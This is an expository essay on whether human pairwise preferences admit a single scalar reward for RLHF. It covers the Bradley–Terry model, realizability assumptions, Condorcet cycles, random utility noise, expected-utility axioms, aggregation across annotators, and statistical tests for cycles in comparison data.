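# Whether a true scalar reward exists for reward models to learn

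## What reward models assume about human judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward behaviour that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a number that predicts their choices. Training then moves the language model toward responses with high numbers while keeping it near its starting point. Developers turned to RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer. It became widely known through InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022.

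Mathematical guarantees for RLHF usually depend on the assumption that people's choices come from a hidden function, which the reward model only has to recover. This function, called the true reward and written r*, is scalar, meaning that it gives each response a single number. It is far from obvious that such a function exists, since people change their minds, disagree with each other and sometimes contradict themselves.

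*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea that preferences can be quantified from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to weigh pleasures and pains to Frank Ramsey's work on probability in 1931. The paper separates the assumption that human preferences exist from the assumption that all of them can be quantified and measured. Some economists doubt that measurement is practical, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about other people's. A few behavioural economists go further and treat preferences as a convenient summary of habits, norms and duties. Reinforcement learning took its tools from control theory, where an engineer can state the goal exactly, such as minimizing the energy a machine uses. RLHF applies these tools to conversation, where no one can state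 the goal exactly.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, which starts with a language model trained to predict text. Developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people, to teach it to follow instructions. But demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is seldom a single correct answer. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

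Reward models are trained on annotators' comparisons of responses. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that reply. Reward training uses the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. These data don't include the annotator's reason, which could have been accuracy, length or the note of caution.

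To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called features (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the whole network until preferred responses tend to receive higher numbers than rejected ones.

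In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. If nothing held the policy back, it could drift toward text on which the reward model is simply wrong. The quantity that training maximises therefore includes a penalty:

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

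The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. For a fixed reward r, the best policy is found by multiplying the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives responses A, B and C one third each, and their rewards are 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy produces them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The best policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. If B's reward were 1.9, the order would be the same, but the policy would produce B almost as often as A.

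Human comparisons are only one source of reward in 2026. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists training on preferences alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program computes verifiable rewards, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible and reserving learned reward models for those no program can check, such as open-ended helpfulness.

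Training has moved toward tasks. An executive of Scale AI, which helps several large developers train their models, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). But human choices still play a part in training the strongest models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the ways crowd workers help improve the company's models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference in the training section of the card for version 5.2.

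### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Fitting numbers to comparisons requires a rule that connects the two. Nearly all reward models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write P(A over B) for the preference probability, the chance that a judge, or a judge drawn from some population, prefers response A to response B for a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model sets

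P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. It turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half, and large positive differences into probabilities near one. An equivalent statement uses the log-odds, the logarithm of P divided by 1 − P: under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B equal r(A) − r(B). For the responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives:

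| Pair | Difference in reward | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.731 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.881 |

The last row follows from the earlier ones. If judges prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, and B to C equally often, then under the model the probability that they prefer A to C must be 0.881, because the log-odds add up to 2. Real judges may prefer A to C at a different rate.

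In practice nobody knows the rewards, and training runs the formula backwards. It looks for the function r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising the loss

L(r) = − average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over all comparisons in the dataset. Under the rewards above, a judge who prefers A to C adds 0.127 to the sum before averaging, and a judge who prefers C to A adds 2.127. The surprising choice costs more, so many such choices would pull the two rewards together. If judges compared only A and B, a hundred times, and chose A in 73 cases, the loss would be lowest at a difference of log(73/27), or about 0.99. When the features are fixed and training adjusts only the final weights, the whole procedure is an ordinary logistic regression on differences between features.

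*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that this loss is the negative log-likelihood of the data if preferences satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula. But a computer can minimise the loss on any set of comparisons, including choices made by coin toss, so a trained reward model is not evidence that the formula describes the people who made the choices.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption. DPO replaces r in the loss with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the starting model's, and so treats the policy itself as a reward function under the same formula.

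### Realizability

A statistical problem is realizable when the function that produced the data is among those the learner could choose. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) states this condition for preferences as two assumptions. One is that there is a function r* such that the preference probability for any pair is an increasing function of the difference in r*. If that increasing function is logistic, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. The other assumption is that r* belongs to the reward class G, the set of functions that the reward model could represent.

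Other papers put both into one line. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that there exists a ground-truth parameter θ* such that the true reward of response a to prompt x is

r(x, a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩

that is, the sum of the features φ(x, a) weighted by θ*. Their analysis does not even pass through human comparisons, because it takes the true rewards as available during training. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) adopts a similar condition under the name "linear reward realizability" and calls assumptions of this type standard.

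These assumptions are standard because they let researchers prove that enough well-placed data brings the learned reward close to the true one. Zhan and colleagues bound how much less true reward their algorithm's learned policy earns than a target policy. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it, provided that they cover the responses the target policy would produce. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, show that with high probability the learned reward lies within a calculable margin of the true reward r* for every prompt and response at once. Li and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts whose features vary in every direction, θ* is the only point within a bounded region where training can settle.

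The number of comparisons needed to learn a reward can be large. The bounds of Zhan and colleagues and of Latham and Moharrami both worsen steeply as the range of possible rewards widens, because large reward differences are hard to estimate from choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges who choose one response over another 99.9% of the time imply a reward difference of 6.9, and a rate of 99.99% implies 9.2. Telling those two cases apart takes thousands of comparisons of a pair on which almost everyone agrees.

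### Existence and expressiveness

Realizability means that some function r* produced the judgments (existence) and that the reward class contains r* (expressiveness). These two claims can fail separately.

Suppose that judges choose by factual accuracy and their choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, but the reward model can respond only to the length of an answer. Then r* exists, but the reward class does not contain it. Even the best length-based approximation differs from r*, so more comparisons will only estimate that approximation more precisely. Latham and Moharrami note that, in general, this approximation error need not vanish as preference data grows. The concern is also practical, since InstructGPT paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion, as Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*.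 A larger network is the natural remedy because it can represent more functions, but Latham and Moharrami warn that fitting a final layer on top of a neural network does not by itself establish that the reward class contains r* (realizability).

If no scalar reward fits human preferences, using a larger network does not help. For example, suppose most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward that matched these preferences would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A reward model of any size has this problem because it gives each response a single number.

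Research on imperfect reward models can easily overlook the question of whether a true reward exists. Shi and colleagues say the two-stage pipeline's key assumption is that the ground-truth reward r* is realizable, meaning that the reward class contains it. They show that when this assumption fails but the policy class still contains the best policy, RLHF can produce a worse policy than DPO. But in every case they consider, human choices follow Bradley–Terry with some r*, so they still assume that a true reward exists.

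Asking whether r* exists also means asking whose reward it is. Latham and Moharrami assign separate true rewards to a target population and a protected group. Most developers fit one function to the pooled comparisons of many annotators, but the pool may have no true reward even if each person has one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling does not recover a neutral human preference, because the score depends on how the developers sampled annotators and which loss they chose.

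### One reward or a family

Even where a true reward exists, comparisons cannot single it out, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 predict the same choices as 2, 1 and 0. The added constant can differ for every prompt, so r*(x, y) and r*(x, y) + b(x) fit any set of comparisons equally well, for any function b of the prompt x. At best, comparisons identify a family of reward functions that agree on the differences within each prompt but can disagree on absolute values and on differences between prompts.

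Adding b(x) is harmless in the training step described above. It multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which rescaling cancels, so the best policy stays the same. The constant matters when someone reads a reward as an absolute quantity. Scores of 2 for an answer about medicine and 1 for a poem do not show that the medical answer is better. Latham and Moharrami face this problem because they require the policy to secure a minimum expected reward for the protected group, and a shift that changes no one's preferences can decide whether the policy passes. The minimum is meaningful only after someone has fixed the zero point. They mention that requiring a minimum improvement over the starting model would avoid the difficulty, but that is a different requirement.

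Theorems that recover a unique θ* from comparisons remove the ambiguity by restricting the reward class. They assume that the feature differences in the data span every direction, which rules out a parameter that only shifts all the rewards for a prompt equally. The zero point then comes from the choice of features rather than from the judges' comparisons.

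## Deciding which true reward is being claimed

"A true reward exists" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may leave another standing. Four versions describe how people actually choose. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. One person's choices follow a ranking, so a higher reward marks the response that the person usually prefers.
2. The frequencies of that person's choices fit a Bradley–Terry scale, so the gap between two rewards gives the probability of each choice.
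3. Averages on that scale are meaningful, so a policy with a higher expected reward is a better policy by that person's own standards.
4. One such scale serves a whole population.

Standard RLHF relies on all four, since developers fit one Bradley–Terry reward to many people's choices and then maximise its average.

Other claims concern an idealised reward, which reflects what people would judge under better conditions. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes a "deliberative reward", the evaluation a person would reach after processing all the relevant information. Other papers stipulate whose preferences count. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. Inconsistent choices by annotators do not directly refute the existence of either kind of reward.

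### A ranking

Here, a judge prefers A to B when P(A over B) is above one half. For a single person, this probability is how often they would choose A if asked many times. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, count a reward as capturing these preferences if it is higher for the preferred response in every pair, regardless of the size of the gap. For finitely many responses without ties, they prove that such a reward exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.

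If the judge's preferences contain a cycle, a reward that matched them would have to be higher for some response than for that same response. Now suppose there is no cycle. Start at any response, move to one the judge prefers to it, and keep moving this way. The walk can never return to an earlier response, because that would complete a cycle. Since there are finitely many responses, the walk must stop, and since there are no ties, it stops at a response that beats all the others. Give this response the highest reward, set it aside and repeat the procedure with the rest. Each response ends up with a higher reward than every response it beats.

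To find out whether a judge's preferences contain a cycle, it is enough to check the responses three at a time, as long as there are no ties. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D also beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D, then A, B and D form one. The same argument applies to longer cycles, so ten responses require checking 120 triples. With ties, this check can miss a cycle. If the judge is evenly split between A and C and between B and D, the cycle of four contains no cycle of three.

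Infinite sets need an extra condition. A judge might always prefer the safer of two answers and consider helpfulness only when they are equally safe, where both qualities vary continuously. These preferences contain no cycle, yet no reward represents them. Each level of safety would need its own interval of rewards, running from the least to the most helpful answer, and these intervals could not overlap. The number line can hold only countably many such intervals, but there are uncountably many levels of safety. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in the 1950s that continuity solves this problem. Roughly, a complete and transitive preference has a continuous utility function if a judge who prefers A to B also prefers everything sufficiently close to A to everything sufficiently close to B.

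Debreu's condition matters for theories that treat responses as points in a continuous space of features, but matters little for text itself. A response is a finite string drawn from a fixed vocabulary, so one could in principle list all possible responses, and a scalar reward can represent any ranking of the items on a list.

A ranking is too little for RLHF, because the best policy also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

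### A Bradley–Terry scale

Because Bradley–Terry log-odds are differences in reward, adding them around a loop gives

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

because every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This total is the cycle sum. Xing proves that the converse holds too. If comparisons connect all the responses and no preference probability is exactly 0 or 1, a Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when every cycle sum is zero. To build it, give one response a reward of zero and reach each of the others through a chain of comparisons, adding up the log-odds on the way. Zero cycle sums guarantee that every route to a response gives the same reward. Only the starting value remains free.

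Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.7, so the odds are 7 to 3 in each case. Odds multiply under Bradley–Terry, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, so the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, a probability of 49/58, or 0.845. If the judge instead prefers A to C with probability 0.7, the ranking A, B, C still holds, but no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences, because the log-odds around the cycle sum to 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847 instead of zero.

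The word "intransitive" can obscure this difference. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) uses it for any departure from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, measured in log-odds. By that definition, the judge with three probabilities of 0.7 is intransitive, even though their ranking is transitive.

A Bradley–Terry scale is a much stronger claim than a ranking. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but the scale has only nine gaps to set freely. Once these are set to match nine of the probabilities, they determine the other 36. But the condition restricts the probabilities only where comparisons form loops. If people compare just one pair of responses for each prompt, there are no cycle sums to check, and some set of rewards will match the probabilities whatever they are.

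In a Condorcet cycle, even the ranking fails. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses, in which each beats the next with probability 2/3:

| Pair | Preference probability | Log-odds | What a reward would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2/3 | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | r(A) > r(B) |
| B over C | 2/3 | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | r(B) > r(C) |
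| C over A | 2/3 | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | r(C) > r(A) |
| Whole loop | | 3 log 2 ≈ 2.079 | r(A) > r(A) |

A Bradley–Terry reward would require the cycle sum to be zero, and the last column rules out every other scalar reward too. A population can produce these numbers even if each member has a consistent ranking.

### Why randomness alone refutes nothing

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in 1927 in which someone can have a fixed reward and still prefer A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday. Each response has a fixed utility, but the person perceives it with a new random error each time and chooses whichever response seems better at that moment. Models of this type are now called random utility models.

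Even a judge who follows Bradley–Terry exactly will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the judge compares each pair once, the choices form such a loop about 13% of the time. If the rewards are equal, the figure is 25%. A few circular choices are therefore no evidence against a true reward. That evidence has to come from the underlying choice probabilities, which take many choices to estimate.

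Bradley–Terry requires some randomness in the judge's choices. If a judge chooses A over B every time, the log-odds of that choice are infinite, and no finite difference in reward can produce them. Such a judge can therefore have a perfect ranking but no Bradley–Terry reward.

Whether noisy comparisons reflect a fixed utility depends on the noise. It is enough that the errors are independent and follow the same continuous distribution for every response. The difference between two errors then has the same distribution for every pair and is as likely to be positive as negative, so P(A over B) depends only on the difference in utility. It is above one half when A has the higher utility, at least for noise without gaps, such as the Gaussian. Bradley–Terry also requires the difference between the errors to follow a logistic distribution. This holds if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel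 distribution (a bell curve with a longer tail on one side) with the same spread for every response.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological explanation for this choice of noise, in which an impression is made up of many small stimuli. If the judge responds to their average, the error is approximately Gaussian, which gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model. If the judge responds to the strongest stimulus, the error often approaches a Gumbel distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. It is hard to say which case better describes someone reading two long answers.

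When some responses have noisier utilities than others, comparisons can still recover the ranking of average utilities, but not their scale. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes a Gaussian model in which each response has its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C, perhaps because C is long and hard to assess. The judge then prefers A to B with probability 0.921, B to C with probability 0.629 and A to C with probability 0.745. C is worse than B on average, yet it is more likely than B to be preferred to A. No model in which the probability rises with the difference between two scores can reproduce these probabilities.

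If the shape of the noise also varies between responses, the choices may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the perceived value of A is 2, 4 or 9, that of B is 1, 6 or 8, and that of C is 3, 5 or 7, with each value equally likely. Each response averages 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. A Condorcet cycle therefore rules out a scalar reward that captures the choices, but the responses may still have fixed utilities that people perceive with this kind of noise.

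Limited attention is one reason why noise might differ between pairs. In Xing's model, the log-odds equal the difference in deliberative reward multiplied by the attention the judge gives to that comparison, plus a term for habits and first impressions. For example, A, B and C might have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with the extra term set to zero. If attention is 1 for A against B and for B against C, but 0.5 for A against C, all three log-odds equal 1. The judge then prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with the same probability, 0.731. As in the 0.7 example, no Bradley–Terry reward fits these probabilities, even though a fixed deliberative reward produced them. If attention were equally low for every pair, all the log-odds would shrink by the same factor and Bradley–Terry would still fit.

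Even when the noise is well behaved, the reward scale depends on the noise distribution. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.7, equal Gaussian noise predicts a probability of 0.853 for A over C, while Bradley–Terry predicts 0.845. Distinguishing the two would take a great many comparisons, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. They differ more when one option is strongly preferred. A 99.9% preference implies a reward gap 3.1 times as large as a 90% preference does under Bradley–Terry, but only 2.4 times as large under Gaussian noise. Both models rank the options the same way, but the choice of noise assumption can change the policy even when the data provide little evidence for either one.

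Bradley–Terry can also be derived without assuming noise. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Gaussian noise violates this axiom, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out. Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions, but he expected the result of complex decisions made in stages to depend on how people group the options. Choosing between two detailed answers to a medical question looks more like a complex decision.

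### When the average reward means something

A policy produces each possible response with some probability, so choosing between policies means choosing between lotteries over responses. RLHF ranks these lotteries by their average reward, apart from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a policy that always writes B ties with one that writes A or C with equal probability. But if C is dangerous, the judge may much prefer to get B for certain. We cannot infer this preference from the judge's choices between single responses.

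John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when preferences between lotteries follow an average. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate their theorem for reinforcement learning. A person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility exactly when the person's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
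- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery into A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The theorem fixes the utility except for its zero point and its unit, much as with temperature scales.

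The best-known failure of independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the version in LessWrong's *decision theory faq*, people first choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. They then choose between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Many people take the certain $24,000 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second. But the second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of nothing mixed into each, so independence requires the same choice both times. No utility function can explain both choices, because these people value certainty in itself. A developer who would pay extra to cut the risk of a dangerous answer from 1% to zero, but not from 67% to 66%, has the same kind of preference.

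Wanting variety causes a similar problem. If two poems are equally good, every policy that mixes them has the same expected reward as one that always writes the first or always writes the second. A developer who prefers the mixture, so that users don't all receive the same poem, violates independence.

Completeness can fail when responses are good in different ways. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mentions happiness and justice as values that may have no common measure. Similarly, a judge may be unable to rank a tactful reply to a grieving person against a blunt reply that contains more useful information. If the judge is indifferent between them, correcting a typo in the blunt reply should make the judge prefer it. If the judge still can't decide, the two replies are incomparable for that judge, and no pair of numbers expresses this.

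Annotation can hide incomplete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry notes that completeness holds automatically if preference means what a person chooses when forced to choose. Completeness is doubtful if preference means a considered judgment that one option is better. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes an eight-point scale used for early Claude models that had no middle option, so annotators had to pick a side. A tie button helps only partly, since people may press it both when two responses are equally good and when they can't compare them.

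Lambert argues that RLHF relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem even though essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold there. Preferences drift, depend on framing, can become intransitive when the options are complex, and combine many qualities. These objections differ in strength. Intransitivity directly contradicts an axiom, but combining many qualities doesn't, because a person with fixed rates of exchange between accuracy, tone and length can place them all on one scale. Preferences that drift or depend on framing can still be described by a separate utility function for each time and context, but not by one that holds across all of them.

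Even if all four axioms hold, they do not justify averaging the Bradley–Terry reward. The theorem derives a utility from choices between lotteries, while the Bradley–Terry reward comes from how reliably people choose one response over another. Suppose a judge prefers the version of an answer without a typo 99.9% of the time, but prefers a correct drug dose to a subtly dangerous one only 73% of the time, because the error is easy to miss. The rewards differ by 6.9 for the typo and by 1 for the dose, so the typo counts about seven times as much in expected reward. Maximising expected reward makes sense only if the judge satisfies the axioms and the Bradley–Terry reward also matches the judge's utility, up to the choice of zero point and unit. Theoretical work on RLHF seldom states the second condition separately.

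Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom for rewards that accumulate over many steps. It concerns how putting an extra step before two options affects the preference between them. Standard RLHF does not need this axiom, because the reward model scores a complete response once. It matters when an agent receives rewards throughout a long task.

### One scale for a whole population

If everyone in a population has the same Bradley–Terry reward, the pooled preferences fit it too. If people's rewards differ, the pooled preferences fit a Bradley–Terry reward under the same condition as a single judge's, which is that every cycle sum is zero. That condition can fail even when everyone agrees on the ranking. Suppose half the population has rewards of 6, 3 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half has 2, 1 and 0. The pooled probability of preferring A to B is 0.842, and it is the same for B over C.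 Bradley–Terry then predicts 0.966 for A over C, but the pooled value is 0.939. They differ because pooling averages probabilities, and the average of two logistic curves is not generally a logistic curve.

Random utility models also provide a common scale, by treating differences between people as noise. In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), each response has a utility that everybody shares plus a private utility that varies from person to person. The shared part determines which response more people prefer, and the distribution of the private part determines how large the majority is. If the private utilities are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives the Bradley–Terry model.

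Independence is a strong assumption about taste. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) illustrates the model with an example in which each person has a separate random taste for each recipe. Taken literally, this means that someone who loves one lasagne recipe is no more likely than anyone else to love a nearly identical one. Real tastes are correlated, so a person who likes one short answer will probably like others. These correlations can make the noise differ from pair to pair, so that no single scale fits.

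A population scale can also mean a measure of overall welfare. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society's preferences do too. If society's preferences also treat everyone symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then society's utility must be the sum of its members' utilities, up to the choice of zero point and unit. This sum exists even when pooled choices form a Condorcet cycle, because it uses the strength of each person's preferences as well as their order.

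But each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, so adding utilities requires deciding how to convert one person's units into another's. Choice frequencies don't determine that conversion. In the example of the divided population, adding up the Bradley–Terry rewards would give people in the more decisive half three times as much weight as the others. The more decisive people might care three times as much about the responses, or they might just choose more consistently.

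## Testing comparison data for cycles and for a single scale

Choices between single responses can test whether a judge has a ranking and whether the judge's choice frequencies fit a Bradley–Terry scale. Testing whether averages on that scale are meaningful would require choices between lotteries over responses.

Most preference datasets can't be used to test for cycles or a single scale. They have only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. They also have only one label per pair, which is little evidence of the preference probability, since a judge who prefers A 95% of the time and one who prefers it 55% of the time will both usually answer "A". More prompts don't help, because each prompt can have its own rewards. If a reward model predicts only 70% of new labels correctly, we can't tell from that figure whether the judges are noisy, the model missed something in the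 text, or no single scale exists.

### Collecting the votes

A test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with many votes on every pair. Three responses form one triangle and five form ten, each of which could cycle in either direction. When the votes cover every pair, checking the cycle sums of triangles is enough, because the sum around any longer loop is a total of triangle sums. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) gives a formula by which only 36 of the 120 triangle sums for ten responses are independent, and the rest follow from those.

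If twenty votes on a pair come from twenty people, the test describes the preferences of the pool, which can have a cycle even if none of its members do. Testing one person's preferences requires repeated votes from that person, which are harder to collect because someone who remembers a pair may repeat the earlier answer. Psychologists try to prevent this by putting filler questions between repetitions and spreading the sessions over weeks. This probably works less well for long answers, which are easier to recognise than the abstract gambles used in those experiments.

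Each pair also has to appear in both orders equally often. Suppose three responses are equally good and a judge picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. If the pairs always appear as A–B, B–C and C–A, the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6. Showing both orders equally often makes all three probabilities 0.5.

### Running the test

With the votes in hand, the procedure is:

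1. For each pair, compute the share of votes that each response received. These shares estimate the preference probabilities.
2. To test for a ranking, look for triples in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with more than half the votes.
3. To test for a Bradley–Terry scale, convert the shares to log-odds and add them around each triple. If a vote was unanimous, first add half a vote to each side, since the log-odds would otherwise be infinite.
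4. To allow for sampling noise, fit the best ranking or scale and simulate new votes from it, with the same number of votes per pair. The result counts as evidence only if the simulations rarely produce cycles or cycle sums as large as the real ones.

The noise in a cycle sum can be roughly estimated by adding the variances of the log-odds around the loop. For a pair with n votes and preference probability P, the variance is about 1/(nP(1 − P)). Take the judge from the previous section who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7. The cycle sum is 0.847, but with 20 votes per pair its standard error is 0.845, so the result could easily be chance. Detecting a cycle sum of this size four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 160 votes per pair.

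In a Condorcet cycle where each option beats the next with probability 2/3, the cycle sum is 2.079, and about 25 votes per pair would show that it isn't zero. Showing that the preferences form a cycle takes about 85 votes per pair, because that requires evidence that each of the three probabilities is above one half.

Using many prompts reduces the number of votes needed for each. The test divides each prompt's cycle sum by its standard error, squares the result, and averages the squares over all prompts. If Bradley–Terry holds, the average should be about 1. If every prompt had a cycle sum of 0.847 and 20 votes per pair, it would be about 2. With 200 prompts, an average that large would almost never occur by chance if Bradley–Terry held. It would therefore show that a Bradley–Terry scale fails for some prompts, but not which ones.

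Okahara and colleagues offer a Bayesian alternative that splits the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder, and estimates the uncertainty of both. It also gives the probability that the preferences satisfy each of three conditions. Suppose A beats B with probability at least one half, and so does B against C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the probability that A beats C to be at least one half, which is the ranking claim with ties allowed. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. Bradley–Terry implies the strong condition, so preferences that violate it cannot fit the scale but may still fit a ranking.

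### Why single votes mislead

Individual votes can form cycles even when the underlying preferences contain none. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C. The ranking is A, B, C, and a single scale fits almost perfectly, since the Bradley–Terry model predicts 0.692 for the last pair from the first two. If a judge votes once on each pair, independently, the votes form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.112. A count of cycles would therefore find them in about 22% of such triples.

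The number of cycles barely changes when the preferences violate the assumptions. The judge with three probabilities of 0.7, whom no Bradley–Terry scale fits, produces cycles 21% of the time. A judge whose true preferences form a Condorcet cycle, with each probability at 5/9, produces them 26% of the time.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, and with independent votes, the chance of a cycle is at most p(1 − p), where p is the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C). This is never more than one quarter, so a published cycle rate above 25% would be evidence against a single scale, while a lower rate is compatible with one.

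Taking the majority of several votes per pair reduces cycles, but slowly. In the 22% example, majorities of three votes still form a cycle 19% of the time. The rate falls to about 5% with 21 votes and to below 0.1% with 101.

### The dispute over Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which used five gambles designed to produce a cycle. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with gamble e, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as a shaded part of a disc. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

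Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices tended toward this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they judged every pair of gambles 20 times, with filler gambles in between. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and his statistical test rejected it for five. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

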